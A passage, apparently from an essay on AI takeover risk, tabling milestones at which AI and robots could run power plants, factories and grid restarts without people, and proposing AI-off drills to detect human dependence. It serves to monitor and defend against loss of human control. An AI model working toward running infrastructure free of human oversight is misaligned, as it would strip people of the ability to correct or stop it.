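| Gas turbines | Site workers take them apart for inspection | Robots complete a major overhaul, including fitting the spare parts |
| Spare parts | People run the factories and the supply chains behind them | Factories make transformers and chips for months without staff |
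| Off-grid AI sites | Technicians run the power plant | A site runs for a year without a human visit |
| Blackouts | Human operators direct the restart | AI restarts a regional grid without them |

The last of these would be especially informative, because restarting a grid means dealing with damaged equipment and unexpected failures while communications may be down. Utilities could check at any time whether people can still manage without the AI, by holding regular drills in which staff run and restart part of the grid with it switched off. If staff started failing those drills, people would have come to depend on the AI, even if it still depended on them for repairs.
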